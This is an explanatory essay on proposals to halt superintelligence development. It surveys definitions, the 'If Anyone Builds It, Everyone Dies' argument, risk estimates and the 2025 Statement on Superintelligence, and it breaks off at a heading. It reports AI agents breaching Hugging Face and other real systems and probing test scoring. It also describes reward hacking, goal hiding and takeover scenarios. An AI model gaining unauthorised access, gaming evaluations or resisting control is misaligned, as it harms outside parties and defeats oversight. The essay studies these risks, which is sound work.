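# Whether to halt the pursuit of superintelligence

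## What superintelligence is and what halting its pursuit could mean

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would substantially outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2025, scientists, politicians, clergy and some of those companies' employees have asked governments to prohibit, postpone or slow the attempt. People in this dispute often use the same word for different things. A "ban" may be permanent or temporary, and a "goal" may be a forecast or an ambition.

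### From Good's machine to the 2025 statement

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the idea of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the proviso that it must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

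Half a century later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) quoted Good's passage in *Superintelligence* and warned that an intelligence explosion would carry major risks to human existence. The book's second chapter defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "intellect" could cover enhanced biological brains as well as machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a prohibition published in October 2025, covers only AI systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

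Good measured his machine against the cleverest individual. "All humans" is less clear, because it could mean each person individually or humanity working together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) found that some experts use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest minds and others for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. These standards are far apart, since a machine could outperform any single physicist and still fall short of the physics profession as a whole.

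The hedges "virtually" and "essentially" are needed because on some tasks nothing can do better than a competent person. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could not beat a human who plays correctly.

### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

Computers have outperformed people at single tasks for decades. The chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it more accurate than the most capable scientists. Neither system is a superintelligence, because neither can do anything else. Bostrom recounts that a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor proved enough to play chess like a grandmaster, though it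 had once seemed reasonable to suppose that this would require a high degree of general intelligence.

Performance and generality are separate scales. Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by both in a table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. The highest performance level is for systems that outperform 100% of humans. At that level, the narrow column lists AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish, while the general column lists artificial superintelligence as "not yet achieved".

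Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence and matches people across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI at roughly the level of the median human, while Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as AI at human level across all cognitive domains. For example, a single AGI program could keep a firm's books, then learn to translate contracts, then plan a delivery network, each about as well as an ordinary employee. A superintelligence would do all of this better than the best accountant, translator and planner, and would also outdo the best AI researchers.

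AGI and superintelligence may arrive close together in practice. Current models already exceed people in many respects but lack generality, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, as *From AGI to ASI* points out. A law that permitted AGI and banned superintelligence would have to find a line between them. Some critics think the concept of superintelligence is too contested for policy, and *AI as Normal Technology* makes this argument.

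### Recursive self-improvement and alignment

Recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's chain of machines designing machines, means that AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. At present human researchers think of ideas, write code and run experiments, and their number and speed limit progress. If AI systems took over that work, their own ability would set the pace, and each better system would speed up the search for the next. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. Part of the loop already exists. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, AI wrote a few percent of the software at the AI company Anthropic in early 2025 and now writes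 over 80 percent. But the loop is incomplete while a company's staff still choose what to build and judge the results. Not everyone expects such rapid progress. In an expert survey that Bostrom reported in 2014, the combined sample put the chance of superintelligence following human-level AI at 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Bostrom thought a fast transition more likely than the respondents did.

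Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. This is hard because a modern system's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from code that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and the behaviour emerges from them. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can edit the weights by hand afterwards to install a chosen goal. Training can therefore produce a system that does something close to what its makers wanted, but not quite the same. For example, a system told to write a program that passes a set of tests may find a way to pass them without writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and current models do it despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome, since a perfectly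 aligned system would also carry out the aims of a tyrant.

### Four meanings of "halt"

A prohibition is a legal ban, which can be temporary or permanent. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes an American bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Legislatures can repeal their own laws, so "permanent" means that the ban includes no terms for ending it.

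The prohibition the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025 would stay in force until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable. People may support a conditional ban like this only because they believe nobody is ready to build superintelligence, without believing it is wrong in itself.

A moratorium is a temporary stop agreed between parties, usually states. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. This resembles a conditional ban, but governments bind one another, and each wants proof that the others are complying. Inspectors can count computer chips and estimate the work those chips do, but they cannot measure how intelligent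 a secret system might become. The draft therefore relies on a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a system. Calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The draft would also stop progress well short of superintelligence, before anyone had built an AGI able to automate AI research.

In a slowdown, AI development continues at a deliberately reduced pace, which some companies call "pacing". More than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a July 2026 statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Berliner Zeitung, they wanted the US government to work with other states on tools that could throttle AI development if needed. Superintelligence can remain the goal during a slowdown, so supporters of a ban do not regard a slowdown as a weaker version of their proposal.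 Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writes that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He would be right if researchers could not use the extra time to make progress on alignment. If they could, a slowdown would reduce the risk, and the dispute would be over whether the reduction was enough.

Writers use these terms interchangeably. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt uses "prohibition", "pause" and "moratorium" within a few paragraphs for what seems to be one proposal. A 2023 open letter also asked for a moratorium, but only a fixed six-month one on AI experiments, to allow time for writing safety rules. Nobody put it into effect. Whichever word a writer uses, readers have to check who would stop, what they would stop doing and what would allow them to start again.

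### Two meanings of "near-term goal"

Calling superintelligence a near-term goal can mean forecasting that it could arrive within years or recommending that people aim for it now. Company announcements tend to state an ambition to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described his firm as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes this description critically. It describes OpenAI's aim but gives no date for achieving it.

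When people expect superhuman AI to arrive is a separate question from whether they want it, as the views of two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, show. Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate by Yoshua Bengio that superhuman AI is 5 to 20 years away, with 95% confidence. Bengio also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that human-level AI will take years if not decades and that language models of the current type cannot reach it. Yet he looks forward to "super-smart" systems that will help science and business. New evidence about the speed of progress can show whose forecast is better but not whether superintelligence is worth building, though a short forecast does leave less time to decide.

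### Catastrophic and anthropological risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of deaths or loss of human control on a global scale, up to extinction. It includes outcomes short of extinction, such as people permanently losing the ability to direct their own affairs, or an engineered disease killing a large part of humanity.

Anthropological risk is the risk that a technology damages how people understand and value being human, even if nobody is killed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes an example Turing gave in 1951. He imagined that machines came to think more intelligently than people, but that people kept them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Nobody in this example dies or loses control, so the harm is only anthropological. Better alignment would not remove it, since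 the machines already obey.

Many harms belong to both kinds. People who handed every important decision to machines might lose both control of their future and their sense that human judgement is worth exercising. One cause of the second loss is what popes writing about technology have called the "technocratic paradigm", which means judging what matters only by efficiency, control and profit.

### Three doctrines about what is coming

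People debating a halt disagree about whether superintelligence is near and what it would do. In September 2025, Amadori and colleagues collected public statements by researchers, executives and commentators and sorted them into three doctrines.

| Doctrine | Is superintelligence near? | What would advanced AI do? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Probably, within years | Give the first state or company to build it decisive power over all others |
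| Extinction | Probably, within years | Escape human control, then kill or permanently disempower humanity |
| Replacement | Usually thought distant, with some exceptions | Take over much human work while states and economies survive in recognisable form |

Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about the speed of progress but disagree about alignment. The first group assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to control it, while the second believes that nobody is on course to achieve this in time. The replacement doctrine covers the widest range of opinion, from people who expect AI to raise productivity and create jobs to people who expect almost no paid human work.

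Individuals often fit more than one row. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies may be able to turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, a view that belongs to the dominance doctrine. He has also put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and has written an essay about cured diseases and doubled lifespans that Amadori and colleagues class under replacement. They acknowledge this overlap.

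Their sorting also relies on chosen quotations rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. They are not neutral either, since Miotti is one of the four authors and his non-profit, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill for a prohibition in the US Congress.

The paper is good evidence that informed people disagree widely about the chance that AI ends in extinction. It repeats a list of personal estimates that runs from 0% for LeCun to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has studied the danger for longer than almost anyone. The individual figures are less reliable than the spread. The list puts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, at 50% because he told an interviewer he was "kind of 50-50" on whether humanity would find a good way forward. Elsewhere, the paper cites his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within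 three decades.

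## The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known statement of the case that superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments should therefore stop companies from building it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because he thought humanity was not going to solve alignment (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The book is less resigned and ends by asking for a worldwide halt. MIRI has since drafted a treaty to bring one about.

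The title is deliberately blunt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, some people who worry about AI prefer a moderate message that keeps companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public may act if somebody states the danger plainly. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally, but a *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong explains that their claim is about a superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques and under roughly today's conditions. The LessWrong reviewer agrees, but would put "probably" before "dies".

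### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Developers grow modern AI through training and do not design it line by line, so nobody can explain in detail why a system behaves as it does.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. It produces whatever internal drives happened to score well.
3. A capable system with other goals has reason to take resources and resist correction, because both would help it with almost any goal.
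4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. People would get no second attempt, because nobody would survive to learn from the first.

None of these premises depends on who builds the superintelligence or what the builder wants. With most dangerous technologies, the owner matters a great deal. A nuclear missile threatens its owner's enemies and does nothing until the owner launches it, but a superintelligence with goals of its own would serve no owner. A conscientious company and a reckless one that used the same training methods would be equally unable to choose its goals, as would a democracy and a dictatorship. Believers in the dominance doctrine want the right side to build superintelligence first, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a disaster whoever built it. A company's promise to be more careful than its rivals does not answer their argument unless the company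 also knows how to align a superintelligence, and they think nobody does.

### Growing an AI, and the analogy with evolution

An algorithm called gradient descent sets a system's weights. For each batch of text, it calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected the system's predictions, then adjusts all the weights to improve them. The finished system works, but the engineers who trained it cannot identify the part that causes it to flatter its users.

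Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with ordinary engineering in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the book's online supplement. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of NASA's seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Researchers seldom dispute that AI is poorly understood, but they have found some concepts inside language models that people can recognise, and they may find more.

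The claim that training produces unintended goals is more controversial, and the book's fourth chapter supports it with an analogy. Natural selection "trained" human beings on a single measure, how many copies of their genes they passed on. It produced creatures who enjoy sex but use contraception, which defeats the measure. Even biologists who understand what natural selection favoured use contraception. Similarly, an AI could learn exactly what its developers wanted and still want something else. The difference might show only once greater ability gave it options it never had in training.

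The analogy is weakest where it puts developers in the place of natural selection, which has no intentions. Developers choose the training text, set the tasks, decide what to reward, and can stop to inspect the result. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore proposes the dog as a better comparison. Over some ten thousand years, people bred wolves for good behaviour around humans and got animals with lower stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprompted.

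Gradient descent should also be more efficient than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while the algorithm adjusts every weight on every example. A language model also already has concepts that no genome contains. It can define reproductive fitness well, for example, or list what people want from a companion animal. Developers can try to tie such concepts to the model's motives. The essay admits that understanding what people want does not guarantee acting on it, but holds that training has linked the two in many cases, such as when models respond gently to users in distress.

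Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and think the differences make things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which must specify an entire brain. So little space favours simple solutions, and the simplest way to produce an ancestor who looked like a good friend was to produce one who really was. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it depends less on simple solutions. It may produce an AI that talks like a friend without being friendly, just as an AI can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

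Yudkowsky and Soares are right that kind words from a language model are weak evidence that it is kind. But their argument shows only that training could produce a model that imitates kindness, and nobody knows how often that happens.

The dog comparison is also limited, because a breeder can tell a gentle dog from a vicious one. People training a system much smarter than themselves may be unable to tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good, and so would reward both. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. Even the selective-breeding essay concedes that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humans with better owners.

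*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger, makes the argument without appealing to evolution. Bensinger argues that training for success tends to produce many internal drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. Today's systems already show signs of conflicting drives, and companies' fixes address only the symptoms. For example, a model that follows its rules in English may break them when the user switches to Portuguese. This version has the advantage of being testable. If fixes began to hold up in situations very unlike training, the case for unintended goals would weaken.

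### Would it seek power, and would it win?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to seek power. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of making paperclips could both do more with more computers, and neither could do anything once switched off. Such a system could harm people without hating them, just as a builder can drain a pond without having anything against the frogs.

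All this assumes that an AI wants something. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never establishes this, though the reviewer has since added evidence on the other side. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, models graded transcripts after reading that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. They gave positive judgements about 74% of the time. When the instructions said instead that a positive judgement would lead to punishment, the share fell to 3%. The models may simply have picked up a human reluctance to get others into trouble, and changing a grade is very different from seizing power. But the result counts against the view that these systems have no preferences about anything beyond their task.

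Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, thinks that even a misaligned and very capable AI might choose not to rebel. If it disliked risk, it might prefer a guaranteed share of resources under a deal with humans to a gamble on taking everything. Bensinger replies that taking control is a gamble only while the AI is weak. Once it could win safely, a cautious AI would have reason to take over, since humans left in charge might build a rival system. He also expects an AI to keep promises only while it needs to. This is a good answer for a superintelligence, but it is less convincing for the weaker systems that would come first, which would have a lot to lose. MacAskill hopes to use those weaker systems for alignment research.

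Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but they do not claim to know how. A beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict a single move. The second part of their book tells a story in which an AI called Sable defeats humanity, but The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the story as one illustration among many rather than a forecast.

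Chess players start with equal pieces, but an AI would start with no army or factories and would have to get them through people or through machines that people run. How much that would hold it back depends partly on how people treat the AI. Bensinger recalls that researchers spent years debating whether a superintelligence could persuade people to let it out of a sealed computer. Companies have since connected their strongest systems to the internet as fast as they could.

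An AI that defeated humanity would not necessarily kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book fails to explain why humans keep monkeys around. But some people care about monkeys, and habitat loss has still brought many primate species close to extinction. An AI indifferent to humans could destroy them as a side effect of using the land and energy they need. Still, the claim that everyone would die needs more argument than the claim that humans would lose. Amadori and colleagues describe a slower kind of defeat, in which people hand over one job after another until AI systems run the economy and the state. That outcome would falsify "everyone dies", but it would hardly be a reason to build superintelligence.

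### Gradual progress and the single attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once an AI can defeat humanity, because a failed test would then kill the testers. Until then, engineers can test only systems that could not defeat humanity.

Critics of the book expect AI to improve gradually, with many chances to correct mistakes. MacAskill imagines people aligning a system slightly below human level, then working with it to align a slightly better one, and so on. His best guess is that if AI fully automated AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one year. He puts the probability of a much larger jump at 10 to 20%.

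Collier, in *More Was Possible*, criticizes the book for not fully explaining some of its premises. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she added that the book's scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the first two parts are the best explanation available to general readers of the basic danger. But he thinks the book neglects crucial counterarguments, and it did not convince him of its thesis. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone develops superintelligence.

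Quintin Pope had already disputed, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that human history is evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with almost no change in their brains, and their abilities took off once they could pass a useful amount of knowledge to the next generation. Before then, each person learned a huge amount during their lifetime, and nearly all of it was lost when they died. AI developers have never thrown away learning on that scale, so Pope expects no similar jump in AI.

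Bensinger answers that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. In the Sable story, AI progress stalls at around human level and the disaster happens anyway. He compares the gradualists to a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army still grows large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's loyalty before that day is poor evidence of his loyalty afterwards. Bensinger thinks a slower approach helps about as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

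The comparison is good, but it leaves out what the ruler could do in the meantime, such as question the officers, read the general's letters and put loyal people in key posts. Whether that would be enough depends on how well the general can hide his intentions. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all such work, including work by AI systems, will fall short. Bensinger answers that humans with weak AI helpers would mislead themselves, and that helpers clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to have unwelcome goals. He may be right, but this is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet, and it is much less certain than the existence of a threshold.

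Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would understand the warnings they got on the way. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes the *Titan*, a tourist submersible whose owner, OceanGate, had fitted its carbon-fibre hull with sensors to detect damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the *Titan* imploded, killing everyone aboard. The readings were useless to OceanGate because it had no theory of which ones meant danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment researchers have no such theory either. More hopefully, the case also shows that people can act on a warning they only half understand, if they are willing to stop. OceanGate's director of marine operations had told management in 2018 that the design was unsafe, and the company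 could have stopped then.

### Which premise carries most weight

Engineers who want permission to run a dangerous system often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that breaks the claim "this is safe" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the same structure to lay out the book's argument that building superintelligence with current techniques causes catastrophe for civilisation. That conclusion rests on four smaller claims, all of which have to be true.

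| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques lead all the way to superintelligence | Abilities have grown steadily with computing power, but the trend may not continue |
| Unaligned | Nobody can specify or inspect the goals, the system seeks power, and indifference to humans is enough to kill them | Theory, plus experiments on narrow systems that may not carry over to language models |
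| Overpowers | The system gains a decisive advantage and escapes containment | Research shows that AI acts faster than institutions, while studies of how it could gain power are mostly informal |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the system hides its goals until then | Mostly logic, plus signs that current models can recognise their own situation |

In one of the experiments, researchers trained an AI to play a video game called CoinRun, collecting a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the far end anyway. It could still play the game well, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

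The top claim needs all four supports, so the structure doesn't rank them, but it does make it easier to see what happens when one fails. If current techniques cannot reach superintelligence, the danger is further away, but it can still be true that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. If the system is aligned, its power to overwhelm humanity does no harm beyond what its developers intend. If a system is both superintelligent and hostile, it takes little further argument to show that it could win, or that people could not recover afterwards. The argument's strength therefore depends mostly on the claim that the system would be unaligned. MacAskill and the selective-breeding essay direct much of their criticism at that claim.

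Some arithmetic shows how much confidence the title requires. Assume that someone has built a superintelligence, and let *U* stand for "it is unaligned", *O* for "it overpowers humanity" and *I* for "the result is irreversible". Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(*U*) × P(*O*, given *U*) × P(*I*, given *U* and *O*)

If each factor has a probability of 90%, the product is about 73%. To be 95% sure of catastrophe, a person would need the factors to average more than 98%. A reader who gives each factor only 70% gets 34%, which is too low to justify the book's title but still an appalling risk. These numbers are illustrations, and multiplying can mislead people who forget that the probability of each later factor assumes the earlier ones are true. If *U* and *O* are both true, for instance, *I* may be nearly certain.

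Barrett and colleagues place superintelligence in the hardest of four classes of system, those with no predecessors and no mature theory. Nobody can check claims about it against experience, so critics have to judge the quality of the reasoning. The paper also lists what the book leaves out, including the possibility of safer training methods, such as the honest and disinterested predictor that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in July 2026. The book's argument therefore covers any builder, but not every method. Barrett and colleagues add that the case for a treaty depends on two more claims, that it is the best remedy and that states must adopt it now, and they think the book argues these "far less fully".

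### What the 2026 incidents add

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book before the most serious AI incidents so far. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, some of the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report the same month. The company had traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

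Other companies had similar trouble. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that a system can pursue something its developers did not intend. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents also gained access that nobody had given them, coordinated in large numbers and got past barriers that a leading company had trusted. This behavior fits the book's account of how an unintended goal leads a system to take resources.

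The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so the idea of attacking computers was not their own. An interest in how one test is scored is also different from a lasting ambition to take power. In the misconfigured Anthropic tests, a model that mistook a real target for part of the exercise would have shown poor judgement rather than a willingness to harm outsiders. People also noticed, stopped the agents and investigated, which was possible because the agents were weaker than the people overseeing them. The incidents therefore cannot test the premise that there is no second attempt.

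They also don't settle the argument with the gradualists. MacAskill's chain allows for failures that people survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares also expected any such failures to come from weaker systems, and they warned in *Will there be warning shots?* that companies might respond by asking to build something smarter. They described the world's reaction to earlier signs as a collective shrug. The reaction in 2026 was stronger, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, which counts a little against Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about people.

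Later tests matter more because they can show whether developers have removed the cause. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that the problem disappears as systems improve.

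### How experts estimate the risk

Many of the probabilities quoted come from interviews, podcasts and social media, and are hard to compare. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40%, but has also given 1 to 10% on a podcast, and says the answer depends on what the question means. Jan Leike, who used to co-lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, has given a range of 10 to 90%. Experts' views are even harder to interpret when they give no number. MacAskill called the risk "enormously important" in his review of the book. Bensinger thought this could be a polite way of describing a chance of 1 in 10,000, while Shlegeris took MacAskill's estimate to be about 5%.

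Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome arising specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers depend about as much on the question's wording as on any settled opinion.

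In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, exchange arguments for months. By the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to an event without precedent.

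None of these figures directly tests Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, because survey respondents were estimating what will happen overall. Someone who expects governments to prevent superintelligence, or who thinks it will come after 2100, could give a very low number and still agree with every premise in the book. The low medians do show that only a minority of respondents consider extinction nearly certain.

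Commentators disagree about how much it matters whether doom is nearly certain. Bensinger says that nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replies that the book does not argue for a 10% risk, and that a risk of that size calls for many partial measures at once, including the ability to slow AI down later. He worries that readers who hear that only a global ban can save them will decide that a ban is impossible and give up. Shlegeris also rejects the claim of near-certain doom, but grants that much weaker claims would be enough to guide most decisions.

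## The Statement on Superintelligence and its two conditions

On 22 October 2025, a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which people could sign without believing that doom was nearly certain. The institute is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

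In the preamble, the institute grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then lists the harms it fears from superintelligence. People could become economically obsolete and lose power, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. Superintelligence could also threaten national security and cause human extinction. Solving alignment would not prevent several of these harms, so it would not satisfy everyone who signed.

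### Who signed

Chase Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists people who rarely sign anything together. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are among the best-known AI researchers alive. Susan Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon is an ally of Donald Trump. Admiral Mike Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. The clergy include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Prince Harry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson also signed.

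The list soon grew to include eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The count was close to 65,000 within weeks, and on 26 July 2026 it was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Signing a web page takes little effort, so the range of the signatories is better evidence of wide concern than their number.

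The signatories do not all want the same thing. Bengio wrote about what scientists must learn to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he seems to regard as a possible destination. The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and Moore thinks that building it would be immoral as well as dangerous. Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, but the institute's own newsletter used the word "ban" in its headline. People can sign whether they expect the conditions to be met in fifteen years or hope they never will be. This probably helped the coalition grow, but a draft law with a definition and a procedure would divide it.

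### The two letters of 2023

The Statement followed two other open letters, one more demanding and one less. In March 2023, the institute asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no company paused. That May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published one sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Signing was easy because the sentence committed nobody to any particular action, and their companies went on building stronger systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the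 pause letter did lasting damage because opponents used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. He places the new Statement between the two letters, since it names something that governments should forbid but does not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

### Moving the burden of proof

In most industries, a company may sell a new product until somebody shows that it is dangerous, but a drug manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The Statement's signatories want a similar rule for superintelligence, applied to development rather than sale.

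This makes their case much less demanding than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% can sign, and so can someone with no estimate. Opponents cannot defeat the Statement by showing that the book's premises are doubtful, because doubt about safety is its reason for waiting.

The signatories still need two other claims. One is that the possible harm is too large and permanent to repair afterwards, because otherwise society could let companies try and then correct their mistakes. The other is that the risk avoided by waiting outweighs the harm of delay. If a safe superintelligence would cure most cancers, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented, and a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe would not justify the wait. Supporting the Statement therefore requires believing that the chance of catastrophe is more than negligible, but not that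 catastrophe is likely.

Superintelligence also differs from medicines in how it can be tested. A drug company can test a new compound on a few dozen volunteers. If humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, developers could not run a small trial first and would have to argue that it is safe from theory and from experience with weaker systems. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for an acceptably low risk, as regulators do for other technologies. That fits the first condition, since scientists can reach a consensus without a proof.

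### Who would certify a consensus?

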